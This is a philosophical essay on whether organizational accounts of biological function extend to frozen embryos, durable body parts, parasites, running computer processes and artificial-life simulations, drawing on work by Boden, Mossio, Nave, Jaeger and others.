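When an embryo is frozen for thirty years, the sodium-potassium pumps in its cell membranes stay intact but contribute nothing to its existence during that time. Philosophers who tie function to self-maintenance can describe these pumps in several ways.

Maturana and Varela allow no interruption of self-production. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, quotes their statement that losing autopoiesis means "disintegration as a unity and loss of identity, that is, death". She explains that, for them, self-production is what makes a living thing a single unit, so the unit can't outlast it. On this view the frozen embryo is dead and its pumps serve no living thing. This would mean that clinics bring dead embryos to life every day, and that a new organism begins whenever a technician warms one. "Disintegration" is also an odd word to use when every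 membrane is still in place and the warmed embryo carries on developing from where it stopped.

Boden disagrees with them about interruption. She argues that life requires metabolism in a strong sense, which includes using energy to build and maintain a body, but she doubts that metabolism has to be continuous. On her view, a spore that could still metabolize in suitable conditions is inactive rather than dead. Youk similarly describes dormancy as preserving a capacity for sustained activity far from equilibrium. If the capacity to resume metabolism is enough, the pumps keep their function, because they will help keep the embryo alive once it thaws.

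The difficulty is saying what counts as a capacity. With sufficiently advanced medicine, a surgeon could perhaps rebuild a corpse until it lived, but this doesn't mean the corpse is merely inactive. A reasonable restriction is that the system must be able to resume activity without anyone replacing or rearranging its parts. This excludes rebuilding a corpse but allows warming an embryo or wetting a tardigrade, which count as providing suitable conditions. Some cases remain unclear, since technicians also have to wash protective chemicals out of an embryo as they thaw it.

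A defender of the organizational account could instead apply the conditions to a whole life. Montévil and Mossio already define constraints relative to a time scale, and dormancy is a normal stage in the life of a spore-forming bacterium. But if a permafrost worm is active for two weeks and frozen for 46,000 years, it maintains itself for less than a millionth of its life. The account doesn't determine how long a period to consider. This defense also doesn't cover frozen human embryos, because freezing isn't a normal stage of human development.

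The remaining option is to say that functions lapse and return. The pumps would lose their function in the tank and regain it on warming, which fits the requirement that a part contribute to maintaining the system. A pump that cracks in storage would then not be defective until the embryo thaws. That may be acceptable, since embryologists wait until they have warmed an embryo to judge whether it has survived.

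Spores make the idea harder to accept because some of their parts work during dormancy. A thick layer called the cortex keeps the core compressed and dry, and a calcium compound inside the core helps keep water out. These parts seem to have functions when other parts would have lost theirs. Yet the spore doesn't renew them while it is dormant, and it didn't make the calcium compound, which came from the mother cell that surrounded the spore as it formed and then broke open and died. To explain these functions, the account has to refer either to the mother cell or to the bacteria that will grow from the spore and form spores in turn.

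Boden's answer, with the restriction on repairs, has the fewest drawbacks. It agrees with how biologists talk about spores and embryos, and it needs no special rule for how long a pause may last. But it makes the energy and decay conditions apply to how a system works when it is active, not to what is happening to it at every moment.

### Parts that the body never replaces

Even an active body contains parts that it doesn't renew. Nuclear tests in the 1950s and early 1960s sharply raised the level of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere, which has fallen steadily since. Plants absorb this carbon and people eat the plants, so the carbon in a tissue shows roughly when the tissue formed. Lynnerup, Kjeldsen and colleagues (2008), in *Radiocarbon Dating of the Human Eye Lens Crystallines*, used this method on the crystallins, the transparent proteins that fill the lens of the eye. In the lens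 cores of 13 dead people, they found carbon dating from around each person's birth. In their best-fitting model, crystallin formation falls to less than 3 per cent of its peak rate after the age of four, and to 0.6 per cent after 25.

The fats in the lens core last as long. *No turnover in lens lipids for the entire human lifespan* found carbon dating from birth in the lens fats of 23 donors. In the experiment reported in *Long-lived metabolic enzymes in the crystalline lens identified by pulse-labeling of mice*, mice ate food containing a rare form of nitrogen for 12 weeks, which labelled any protein they made in that time. More than half of the individual proteins in the lens appeared only in their old, unlabelled form, compared with 1.8 and 2.8 per cent in two neighbouring eye tissues. *Existence of life-time stable proteins in mature rats* found that tendons also keep amino acids from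 early life, while proteins in muscle and liver turn over quickly.

The lens lasts partly because it is almost sealed. *Carbon turnover in the water-soluble protein of the adult human lens* (Stewart, Lango et al., 2013) describes cells in the lens core that have survived since the embryo without a nucleus or most of the other structures cells use to make proteins. But the study also suggests some carbon exchange in the water-soluble proteins, so the isolation may not be perfect.

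Crystallins clearly have a function, since a person without a working lens sees badly. The body maintains them even though it doesn't replace them, so they don't show that a part can have a function without maintenance. Some crystallins stop others from clumping together, and the living cells at the surface of the lens control its water and salts. When this protection fails, the proteins clump and a cataract forms. Without upkeep, the lens deteriorates, though much more slowly than most tissues.

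Tooth enamel is a harder case because the cells that make it are gone by the time the tooth emerges, and the body can't grow it back. Saliva neutralizes acids and restores a little lost mineral, but it would do nearly as much for a transplanted natural tooth. If a dentist replaces the enamel on one tooth with a ceramic crown, the crown does the same job as the enamel on the next tooth, and neither depends much on the body. If the enamel has an intrinsic function and the crown doesn't, the difference must be that the body made the enamel. Boden makes the same distinction when she denies that pacemakers and artificial limbs are strictly alive, however closely they work with the body, because metabolism did not build them.

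The organizational account therefore has to explain the functions of durable parts by their history, as selected-effects theories do, but by history within the individual organism rather than among its ancestors. The decay condition can be kept if it applies to the whole organism, which would certainly decay without activity, rather than to each part.

### Organisms that depend on others

Every animal depends on vitamin B12, which only certain microbes can produce. Some parasites depend on other organisms much more directly. *Rickettsia*, the bacteria that cause typhus, live inside other cells and can take ATP from them in exchange for ADP. *Carsonella*, a bacterium that lives inside sap-feeding insects, has fewer than 200 protein-coding genes and lacks many of the genes that other bacteria use to copy DNA and build membranes.

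Any cut-off for how much an organism must make would be arbitrary. A better test is closure, meaning whether the organism's parts and processes depend on one another. *Rickettsia* makes the transport protein that brings in ATP, and that ATP helps power the making of more transport proteins. The bacterium therefore has a loop of its own, even though it imports some of its energy as ready-made ATP.

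A virus fails this test. It carries the instructions for its protein coat, but the infected cell's ribosomes build the coat and don't depend on it. The bacterium *Carsonella* is an intermediate case. It makes amino acids that its insect host needs, and the insect's cells supply much of what the bacterium can't make, so the loop may belong to the pair. The production condition therefore requires a system to make enough of its own constraints to form a loop, and that system may include more than one organism.

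### Deacon's autogen

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon proposed a hypothetical molecular system, the autogen, that combines self-construction with dormancy. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, describe its two processes:

- **Reciprocal catalysis.** Two catalysts speed up each other's production, as the peptides in an autocatalytic set do. Left alone, they would use up the nearby raw material and drift apart.
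- **Self-assembly.** Molecules that the reactions produce stick together to form a closed shell, as the proteins of a virus's coat do. This happens only where there are enough of these molecules close together.

The reactions supply molecules for the shell, and the shell traps the catalysts before they can drift away. The shell also keeps out raw material, so the reactions stop and the autogen becomes inert. If heat or a collision breaks the shell where there is raw material, the catalysts escape, the reactions start again, and a new shell forms. If there is no raw material, the autogen is lost.

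An autogen's shell seems to have a function by the clauses of the organizational account, because it keeps the catalysts together, the catalysts produce it, and the two do different jobs. But an intact autogen needs no energy and does nothing to maintain itself. It uses energy only when it rebuilds, so it meets the energy and decay conditions only while it is damaged.

Froese and colleagues object that the autogen tends towards complete inactivity unless something outside forces it to react, whereas living things can speed up or slow down their own use of energy. Deacon accepts that the autogen can't start anything by itself and says that he left this ability out to keep the model simple. Unlike the autogen, which opens whenever something happens to break it, a spore opens when conditions are good. Its receptors detect nutrients without using ATP and set off the changes that let water back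 into the core, and a stored compound then supplies the first ATP. The autogen's inability to start anything is a serious limitation in a model of purposeful behaviour, but it matters less for function, because many body parts have functions without starting anything.

If an embryo can be paused for thirty years without harm, then being pausable doesn't by itself show that a program's parts lack functions of their own. The parts that restart the system, and what made them, matter more. A car left in a garage all winter also resumes when its owner turns the key, using its own battery, fuel and cylinders, but it didn't make any of these, and driving it won't make new ones. A thawed embryo restarts using pumps and enzymes made by its own cells or the egg they came from, and within hours it is making more.

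## What a running computer maintains and what others maintain for it

When someone switches on a computer, a small program in a permanent memory chip sets up the working memory and copies the operating system into it from a drive. The operating system then loads and starts other programs. Unlike the pumps in a thawed embryo, every chip involved came from a factory. "The computer" can mean three things, and each depends on power and repair differently.

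The machine is the hardware, such as processors, memory chips, drives and fans, and it stays intact when the power is off. The stored program file is a pattern of electric charge or magnetism on a drive, and it does nothing until a machine loads it. The running process is the execution of the program and its changing contents in working memory. Thousands of processes can run from one file, and ending a process leaves the file and the machine as they were. Data centres can move a running process from one machine to another, so a process, like Jonas's organisms, does not depend on particular pieces of matter.

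### Heat and the cost of erasing a bit

Nvidia's H200, a chip that data centres use to run neural networks, has a power budget of 700 watts. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, ran a demanding test program on three of these chips and found that the memory drew up to 248 watts on average, about 35 per cent of the budget. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the human brain's power use as about 20 watts.

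Nearly all the energy the chip uses ends up as heat. If the chip gives off 700 joules a second to a room at 300 kelvin, the room's entropy rises by about 2.3 joules per kelvin each second. A working chip therefore exports entropy as fast as it creates it, as a heated layer of liquid does.

Some of this heat is unavoidable. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed that erasing information releases a minimum amount of heat, a principle that *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) sets out. Erasing a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 leaves it with one possible state instead of two, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, which at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of heat. At room temperature, or 300 K, that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A 700-watt machine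 working at this limit could erase about 2.4 × 10²³ bits a second.

Real computers use about a billion times more energy than Landauer's limit requires, but the limit still helps distinguish a running process from a stored file because it applies to erasing information, not keeping it. Charles Bennett showed in 1982 that a device could in principle gain and store information reversibly, with no minimum energy use. A process that keeps overwriting its data has to give off heat, while a file can stay on a drive without using energy.

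### Memory that leaks

Most working memory is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). Each cell stores one bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and a transistor controls the flow of charge in and out. The transistor never shuts off completely, so the charge leaks. *ColumnKeeper* (2026) explains that the voltage eventually reaches a level that the chip can't read reliably, and the bit flips.

To prevent this, a circuit called the memory controller regularly signals the chip to refresh its cells. The chip reads a row of cells, amplifies each faint charge back to a full 0 or 1, and writes it back. Each cell is typically refreshed every 64 milliseconds in DDR4 memory and every 32 milliseconds in the newer DDR5. According to *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)* (2026), the interval halves when the chip is hotter than 85°C, because heat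 speeds up the leak. The memory that Olgun and colleagues studied needs a refresh every 32 milliseconds, so its controller sends a command every 3.9 microseconds. Refreshing every 32 milliseconds rewrites each bit nearly a billion times a year.

Engineers set DRAM refresh intervals to suit the leakiest cells. Most cells hold their charge much longer, often for seconds, and cooling the chip extends that time, much as freezing keeps an embryo viable longer.

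Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, measured the heat released by erasing a DRAM cell, using a device in which they could count individual electrons. Erasure always released more heat than Landauer's limit, even when they changed the voltage extremely slowly, and it became still less efficient as they made it more reliable. They traced the extra heat to the way the cell holds a bit. A bit on a magnetic disk has two stable states, like a marble in a tray with two dips, but a DRAM cell has only one. With the gate open, the charge would settle at the same level whether the cell had held a 0 or a 1, so the cell can hold either value only while the gate is nearly closed. A bit in working memory is therefore out of equilibrium as soon as the computer writes it.

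Processors also contain a faster memory called static memory. Each cell has two small circuits that keep each other's outputs fixed. If the first outputs 1, it forces the second to output 0, which forces the first to output 1. The cell needs no refresh, but it loses its bit soon after the power stops.

### Drives, chips and failures

Flash drives also store bits as charge, but they trap it behind insulation, so it leaks far more slowly. New flash memory typically holds data for about ten years without power. Repeated writing damages the insulation, and the industry standard requires a consumer drive at the end of its rated life to keep its data without power for only one year at 30°C, and a data-centre drive for three months at 40°C.

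Chips and cables usually last for years, but a large cluster contains so many that something is often broken. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the specialized chips that train neural networks. If each chip's network link lasts five years on average, or about 43,800 hours, the first failure comes after about 26 minutes on average. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a similar estimate of about one failure every 30 minutes, and explains that a single failure can interrupt a whole training run because the machines work in step.

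Failures are also frequent in real clusters. *AIReSim* (2026) reports that Meta had 466 failures in 54 days while training its Llama 3 models, or one every 2.8 hours, and that hardware caused 78 per cent of them. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM's clusters had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and that the vendor had to repair many of the failures.

| Part | How long it lasts without power | What restores or replaces it |
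|---|---|---|
| Static memory in the processor | Usually well under a second | While it has power, each cell holds its own bit. After a power cut, software reloads the contents |
| Working memory (DRAM) | Reliably for 32 to 64 milliseconds, though many cells last for seconds | The memory controller orders refreshes. After a power cut, software reloads the contents from a drive |
| Program file on a flash drive | About ten years when new, but possibly only months when worn | Many drives rewrite fading data while they have power. People and backup software make copies |
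| Processors, circuit boards and cables | Many years, since most wear comes from use | Technicians and manufacturers |
| Fans and pumps | Many years, for the same reason | Technicians and manufacturers |
| ATP in a human body, for comparison | Minutes without oxygen | The body |

Some parts of a computer thus decay much faster than anything in the table's last row. But how quickly a part decays doesn't determine whether it has a function, because the decay condition also depends on what prevents the decay.

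### The three conditions applied

The machine fails all three conditions. A server can sit in a warehouse for years without power, so it doesn't depend on an energy flow. It makes none of its own parts. Its parts do wear out, but its activity doesn't prevent this and often speeds it up. Kathryn Nave notes in *Every body's gotta eat* that the energy flowing through a machine gradually damages it, whereas the same kind of flow lets an organism rebuild itself.

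The stored file doesn't maintain itself either. Something else has to write it, and it needs no flow of energy to persist. Its charge leaks away over the years, but the file does nothing to stop this.

The running process meets the energy condition because it stops when the power goes off. Like an embryo, it can survive a pause if something preserves its contents. When a laptop hibernates, it copies its working memory to a drive, switches off completely, and later resumes from the same point.

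The process also meets half of the decay condition, since its contents in DRAM would be lost within seconds without refreshing. To meet the other half, the process would have to prevent this decay itself, unlike a thatched roof, which others must maintain.

The production condition is harder for the process to meet. A process creates and discards data, and some processes also create code. A just-in-time compiler translates parts of a program into machine instructions while the program runs, and those instructions then control the process. But no process makes the transistors that carry its current, and even the garbage collector that frees its unused memory usually comes from a file that somebody else wrote.

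The garbage collector meets the first clause of the organizational account, because freeing memory helps to keep the process going. The process also has many parts that do different jobs, as the third clause requires, although it generates few of them itself. But the garbage collector fails the second clause, because the operating system copied its code into memory and the memory controller keeps that copy intact. By the definitions of Mossio and colleagues, the garbage collector is useful to the process, as oxygen is to an animal, but not functional. We have to mention the programmers to explain why it is there.

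### Whether memory contents keep themselves going

The verdict on the process would change if the contents of its memory sustained their own refreshing. Enactivists test for dependence by intervening in one process and watching what happens to another. The refreshing continues unchanged if the computer fills its memory with zeros, and it continues when the program stops. In a sleeping laptop, the memory chips go on refreshing themselves even though the processor is off. But if the refreshing stops, the program soon fails, so the dependence runs only one way.

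This is the toy model of decay, with production supplied from outside. Each refresh pushes a charge to full or to empty, depending on whether it is above or below a threshold, as in the version of the model with a tipping point. But the charge contributes nothing to the circuit that restores it.

There are two partial exceptions. First, a process can sometimes influence whether the machine stays on. For example, an installer may block shutdown until it has finished, which helps preserve its own contents in memory. Second, a bit in static memory holds itself in place, because each half of the cell keeps the other in its present state. While the power lasts, this state maintains itself much as a flame does. But, also like a flame, it makes no distinct parts of its own. The cell's transistors were made in a factory, and they remain when the bit is gone.

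### Error correction, cooling and automatic restarts

Computers repair and protect themselves in some ways. A common form of error correction stores 8 extra check bits with every 64 bits of data. The memory controller calculates the check bits from the data and can use them to find and correct any single bit that later flips. The data and check bits are a little like the two strands of DNA, each of which can serve as a template for repairing the other. But a cell's DNA also specifies the enzymes that do the repairing, whereas the data in memory don't specify the correction circuit.

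Some storage software comes closer to closing this gap. It keeps several copies of every file on different drives and regularly checks each copy against a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents. If a copy is damaged or a drive fails, the software writes a new copy from a good one. If these files include its own code, the stored contents direct their own rewriting, and after enough drives have failed, every remaining copy of the software may be one that it wrote itself.

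Copying alone wouldn't give the software's parts functions. In a note, Mossio and colleagues consider a set of molecules containing a single kind of catalyst that copies itself. They deny that the set has functions, because it contributes to its own maintenance in only one way. If some of the catalysts started making a membrane that kept raw materials in, Mossio and colleagues would attribute functions to the catalysts and the membrane. Storage software also has different parts, such as a routine that checks copies, one that writes them, and an index of their locations. If the software rewrites the files for all of these parts, they help to preserve one another.

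Whether this counts as production depends on what we count as a part. Writing a pattern of charge takes work, and the pattern then affects which currents flow without being changed itself, so it seems to fit Montévil and Mossio's definition of a constraint. But the pattern is a state of a memory cell that a factory made, and the software renews only the pattern. The software's patterns may form a closed loop, but if the production condition requires a system to make the material structures in which its patterns exist, the software does not meet it.

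Cooling control is a simpler case. Most servers have temperature sensors and a controller that speeds up the fans as the chips get hotter. If a chip gets too hot, it slows down and eventually switches itself off. The electronics therefore run the fans that keep them cool enough to work. But if the cooling fails, the chip usually shuts down undamaged, so the cooling mainly keeps the machine running, though it also slows wear.

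Automatic restarts protect a process by abandoning faulty hardware. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a training cluster of thousands of GPUs in which a monitoring system tracks server health, isolates faulty servers and restarts interrupted tasks. This helped the cluster reach 99 per cent effective uptime. Its engineers also excluded machines that had failed before, because these were more likely to fail again even after repair. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) refers to systems with automatic fault detection and recovery as "self-healing", but the computation recovers, typically by resuming on other machines from a saved copy, while the broken machine still needs someone to repair it.

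### Whether upkeep is enough

All these mechanisms help maintain a system, as the first clause requires. The second clause reads "produced and maintained", and a computer would meet it much more easily if it required only maintenance.

Mossio and colleagues (2009) evidently require that an organization both generate and maintain a component for it to be a candidate for a function. They don't discuss a system that maintains something it didn't produce, although by their definitions the thing maintained could only be useful, not functional.

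A transplanted heart is a case of this kind, since the donor's body grew it and the recipient's body maintains it. Yet it seems absurd to deny that its function in the recipient is to pump blood. One reply is that the definition applies to types of trait, and human bodies produce hearts. Another is that the recipient produces the heart in time. Heart muscle continually breaks down and rebuilds its proteins, so after a while the recipient's metabolism has made most of the proteins in the heart.

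The second reply shows that the distinction between production and upkeep hardly matters for most living tissue, because maintaining a perishable part means making it again. A durable part can be maintained without being remade, as when a fan cools a processor for ten years without replacing any of its silicon.

Dropping production from the clause would also let in too much. A sump pump that keeps a basement dry also keeps its own motor from flooding. If the basement also holds the house's boiler, and the house's wiring powers the pump, then the pump and the house help maintain each other, and their parts do different jobs. If upkeep were enough, the pump would have an intrinsic function, even though its owner clearly bought it to keep the basement dry. Someone may accept this, but then intrinsic functions would be common in ordinary machines, and the account would no longer separate hearts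 from hammers very sharply.

### Software that doesn't make its hardware

Jaeger (2023) argues more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that agency, his main concern, depends on self-manufacture. In a cell, the machinery that reads genes consists largely of proteins that the cell made by reading genes. Those proteins also have to fold into the right shapes, which happens only in the chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains. If we compare genes to software and proteins to hardware, each constantly produces the other.

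Engineers, by contrast, keep software and hardware as separate as possible so that one machine can run any program. As a result, a program affects the world only through its users or through equipment that others supply, and it doesn't make the processor that runs it. Jaeger concludes that to overcome this limitation, an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware to its own specifications. Software can rearrange the circuits of chips called field-programmable gate arrays, but he points out that it can choose only among arrangements the chip already allows. He thinks real self-manufacture would need far more flexible materials and a different approach to computing.

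This argument is strong for present computers but weaker for all possible ones, since the separation of software from hardware is a design choice. A program that controlled a chip factory, its suppliers and its repair robots could cause the production of its own processors. Jaeger would say that people had supplied the factory and the program's goals. But a cell also starts with machinery inherited from its parent cell, so the origin of the first equipment can't settle the matter. If the program's factory made its own replacement parts, it would be much harder to deny that the program met the production condition.

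Jaeger also claims that an algorithm can't spend energy to persist, because people can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it works. This is true of the stored file but not quite true of the running process, which persists only while the machine spends energy on it. If the power fails, anything the process had not saved is permanently lost. The claim still holds in one respect, because the machine does the work of keeping the contents intact, on its own schedule.

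### Depending on turnover or merely allowing it

Nave starts with a machine that seems to depend on its own success. Britain's electricity control centre, near Reading, balances supply and demand across the grid. It also runs on electricity, so if it failed badly enough to cause a blackout, it would shut down too once its backup generators ran out. Guy Walker, an engineering professor, described it as closer in some respects to an organism than a machine.

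But the centre's silicon transistors and copper wires survive a blackout, and the centre can carry on as before when the electricity returns. Nave concludes that the centre's activity depends on its own activity, whereas an organism's parts depend on activity for their existence. *Glamour muscles* (Beaulieu and Kriegman, 2023) makes the same point about a phone with a flat battery, which works again once its owner plugs it in.

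Nave also distinguishes between allowing turnover and depending on it. A car can have its wheels replaced and remain the same car, but it doesn't need new wheels to keep existing from day to day. An organism has to keep replacing its material. Food becomes part of the body, whereas fuel passes through an engine whose parts stay the same. Instability alone isn't enough. A uranium-238 atom is unstable, but its decay doesn't power anything that rebuilds it, whereas a cell uses the energy released by the breakdown of some components to make others.

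Frozen embryos and tooth enamel pose some difficulty for this argument. Nave can answer that the embryo needs extreme cold to survive its pause, whereas a transistor survives at room temperature, and that the body as a whole would fall apart without turnover even if its enamel wouldn't. This answer works against the machine but less well against the process, whose contents would disappear in seconds at room temperature. To exclude the process, she has to say that transistors embody it and that charges are only states of the transistors. That description is reasonable, but it relies on the same distinction as the one between a memory cell and the pattern written in it, so the argument from turnover can't justify that distinction independently.

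### Outside supply as a matter of degree

A defender of software could reply that living things also depend on what others provide. Dupré (2025), in *The Meaning of ‘Life’*, calls an organism "hardly autonomous" because it needs a constant intake of energy and usually depends on other species. Microbes help people digest food and help their immune systems develop. In a lichen, a fungus and its photosynthetic partners often can't live without each other. If a lichen doesn't have to be self-sufficient, it seems unfair to require a data centre to be.

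In another note, Mossio and colleagues say that on the organizational account, self-maintenance has nothing to do with independence from the environment. A system maintains itself relative to an environment in which it can control some of the conditions it needs. A server that controls its own temperature might therefore seem to maintain itself in an environment that contains power stations and technicians.

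Moreno and colleagues likewise argue that autonomy comes in degrees. They discuss several measures of it, such as how far a system depends on internal processes instead of outside inputs, and favour the complexity of the controls it exerts on its environment. But they set a minimum. They don't call a candle flame autonomous, even though it can recover from a puff of air, because it only reacts to disturbances and can't select what to do.

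A supply of materials also differs from a supply of finished parts. The bacterium *Rickettsia* imports ATP, but it uses that ATP to make more of the protein that brings ATP in. A data centre installs finished processors, and no ordinary one makes any of the hardware that supplies its power. Its hardware therefore has no loop like the bacterium's, though self-repairing storage software may have one at the level of written patterns.

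The defender could then enlarge the system. A data centre earns money for its owner, who pays for technicians and new chips, so its activity helps to bring about its repair. Mossio and colleagues allow similar loops in their 2009 paper. They suggest that the sound of a heartbeat could have a secondary function because it helps doctors make diagnoses, which in turn helps to maintain the heart. Presumably a loop could pass through technicians in the same way.

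In the medical example, however, the body produces and maintains the heart without the doctor. The data centre has no physical loop without its owner and suppliers, so the closed system would have to include the people and the factories. By Montévil and Mossio's rule about larger systems, the garbage collector would then have its function as part of a business, much as a kidney has its function as part of a body. This may be a real function, but the process would have it only because of how people run the business. The case would be different if a program paid for its computing with its own earnings, since the payments would then depend on what the program did.

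## Artificial creatures inside computer programs

Programmers write garbage collectors because they want their programs to keep running. Other software contains things that nobody wrote to do a job, such as strings of code that copy themselves and evolve. Researchers in artificial life, who try to build lifelike systems out of software, machinery or chemicals, disagree about whether these things are alive. Proponents of strong artificial life hold that a creature that exists only inside a computer could be literally alive. Its parts could then presumably have functions that don't depend on what its programmers intended.

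### The case for life in software

Christopher Langton, a computer scientist who organized the first artificial life conference in 1987, held that life depends on how matter is organized, not on the matter itself. Boden quotes him as hoping to create life in "a virtual medium". Tom Ray, a tropical biologist who built one of the best-known virtual worlds, agreed with him.

Their argument begins with the usual description of living things as organizing themselves, reproducing, adapting and evolving. All of these seem to be patterns of change. Evolution, for example, needs only copying, variation and selection, whatever the copies are made of, so a population of programs can literally evolve. The organizational definition of function can be read the same way because none of its three clauses specifies a material.

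Metabolism is the exception because it involves energy. Langton and Ray reply that computers are physical machines that need energy too. If someone cuts the power, the creatures and their world cease to exist, so they seem to depend on energy as completely as any organism does.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, defends a newer version of this view in Antikythera's *Survival*, where he calls life "inherently computational". He argues that once a system can compute, its physics is irrelevant to the computation, because any general-purpose computer can do what any other can. He also thinks that a pattern is real if recognizing it helps us predict what happens next, which would make a glider in the Game of Life as real as temperature. Yet he says in the same chapter that computation requires energy and self-construction requires matter.

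### A membrane on a grid

Varela (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, a paper he wrote with Maturana and Ricardo Uribe, presented a computer model of a minimal self-producing system. Each square of a grid is empty or holds a particle of substrate (the raw material), a catalyst or a link. The particles move around at random and follow three main rules:

- A catalyst turns two nearby substrate particles into one link.
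- Links bond to one another and form chains.
- Any link may disintegrate into two substrate particles.

A chain of links can close into a ring around the catalyst, forming a membrane. Substrate passes through this membrane, but links and the catalyst don't, so new links collect inside and fill any gap that opens. In the run that *Simulated Autopoiesis in Liquid Automata* (2024) describes, the first link formed at step 1. At step 8, two neighbouring links could not bond, and the ring closed only at step 16, after one of them disintegrated.

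The rules in the 1974 paper don't produce this behaviour. McMullin and Varela (1997) rebuilt the model and found that it needed another rule, which they recovered from unpublished source code. The extra rule stops free links from bonding when they are next to an existing chain. Without it, the links inside the membrane bond to one another and can no longer move to where a repair is needed.

Within the model's world, the membrane decays and the system rebuilds it. But this loop relies on a catalyst that never wears out and that nothing in the model produces. *Selection of Catalysts through Cellular Reproduction* credits a later version, from 1998, with adding a metabolism for the catalyst, and itself simulates cells that reproduce. *Emergence of autopoietic vesicles able to grow, repair and reproduce* (2023) replaces the grid with particles that form small membrane-bound sacs.

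The 1974 model also has no free energy. The catalyst makes links out of substrate, links fall apart into substrate, and both processes run by themselves forever. Real chemicals can't do this without something outside to drive them, and neither could the loop of substances A, B and C. At equilibrium, the catalyst would break links as often as it made them. The membrane on the grid is thus a perpetual motion machine. Within the simulation, it meets the decay condition and part of the production condition, but it meets the energy condition only in the sense that the computer running it needs electricity.

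### Programs that copy themselves

Ray's world, Tierra, dates from the early 1990s and contains no chemistry. He wrote one program, 80 instructions long, that measured its own length, copied itself into free memory and started the copy running. Random errors introduced variation. When memory filled up, a routine called the reaper stopped running old or faulty programs and freed their memory, but left their code in place until another program overwrote it.

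Parasites soon evolved. One kind had 45 instructions and no copying routine of its own, and reproduced by running a neighbouring program's. Boden explains that short programs did well because more of them fitted into the available memory. Ray then set up the Digital Reserve, a virtual space spread across a network of computers, where programs could move around in search of idle memory. He regarded it as an experiment in creating new forms of life.

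Ray wrote Tierra's first program himself, but in 2024 Agüera y Arcas and colleagues showed that self-copying programs can arise without a handwritten ancestor. They filled memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions in their programming language. They repeatedly picked two strings at random, joined them end to end, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and separated the halves. They did not reward copying. In about 40 per cent of runs, a string that could copy itself onto its partner appeared within 16,000 rounds, and its descendants took over.

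Nicolás Hinrichs and colleagues repeated the experiment for *Life as Plasmas* and measured the change with the formula

H_high = H₀ − bpb

Here H₀ is the entropy of the individual bytes, or how evenly the 256 possible values occur in the soup, and bpb is the number of bits per byte the soup takes up after compression. A random soup has an H₀ of almost 8 bits and can't be compressed, so H_high is about 0. If every string were a copy of one string with 64 different bytes, H₀ would be 6 bits but the compressed soup would take up almost no space, so H_high would be close to 6. In the runs where self-copying programs appeared, H_high rose from about 0 to a lasting plateau, and in the others it stayed near 0. Hinrichs and colleagues note that a regular pattern that doesn't copy itself can also raise H_high, so copying should be confirmed by tracing which strings descend from which.

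These experiments weaken the idea that software can only have functions that people assign to it. Nobody wrote the copying loops in the soup, and they exist because earlier loops copied them. On a selected-effects theory, that is a good reason to say they have the function of copying.

The organizational account offers less support for ascribing functions to these programs. A string in the soup does nothing to repair itself, and it lasts until another string or a random error changes it. The population survives by replacing lost copies, much like the set of molecules with a single self-copying catalyst, to which Mossio and colleagues denied functions. Ray's 80-instruction program has different parts for measuring and copying, but they build its offspring and do not maintain the program itself. The organizational account could ascribe functions to these parts only by including them in a larger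 system that extends over generations, as it must also do for reproductive organs.

### Three senses of metabolism

Boden argues that virtual creatures are not alive because they have no metabolism. She distinguishes three senses of "metabolism", and virtual creatures meet only the weakest.

| What metabolism requires | What it admits | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The thing depends on energy for its existence | Virtual creatures as well as organisms | A grain of sand |
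| Each individual has its own supply of energy, which it spends on what it does | Organisms and some robots | Virtual creatures, whose energy supplies are only simulated |
| The individual uses and budgets energy to build and maintain its own body | Organisms, and possibly artificial ones with an unfamiliar chemistry | Virtual creatures and all present robots |

Langton and Ray's point about the power supply establishes only the first sense, which is very weak because, as Boden notes, an active volcano would not exist without energy either.

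The second sense fits the "tortoises" that the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built around 1950. These small battery-powered robots moved around the floor and stopped what they were doing to recharge. Many virtual animals also have an energy level that rises when they eat and falls when they fight or mate. But this level is just a number, and raising it doesn't give the computer more electricity.

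The third sense, the biologist's, corresponds roughly to the energy, production and decay conditions taken together, since the organism has to build a body and then keep it from falling apart. Boden uses the 1996 computer game *Creatures* to show how far a program can go without meeting it. Players raise animals called norns, which have neural networks for brains and a simulated biochemistry of 255 chemicals, including glucose, toxins and antibodies, that react, decay and catalyse one another. The game's main designer considered norns a primitive form of life, and some players mourned them when they died. Boden replies that a norn has no metabolism because it contains no actual glucose.

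Boden considers the objection that biologists could drop metabolism from the definition of life. She answers that progress in biology has made metabolism seem more essential, and that the only reason to drop it is a functionalist view that begs the question. But biologists have only studied organisms made of molecules, so their findings were bound to support a molecular definition. A functionalist could say that Boden begs the question too.

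### Simulation and realization

Boden's remark about glucose is an example of a more general objection. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle pointed out that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to get us wet. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) connects this to what Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind calls the abstraction fallacy, the mistake of treating an abstract description of a process as the process itself. The paper is about consciousness, but the distinction between simulating something and being an instance of it applies to metabolism too.

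Some simulations are instances of what they simulate. A program that simulates adding two numbers actually adds them, and a computer that plays chess against itself produces a real game. Addition and chess consist of patterns, whereas a storm consists of moving air and water. So we can't infer from the storm example whether having a function is more like playing chess or more like raining.

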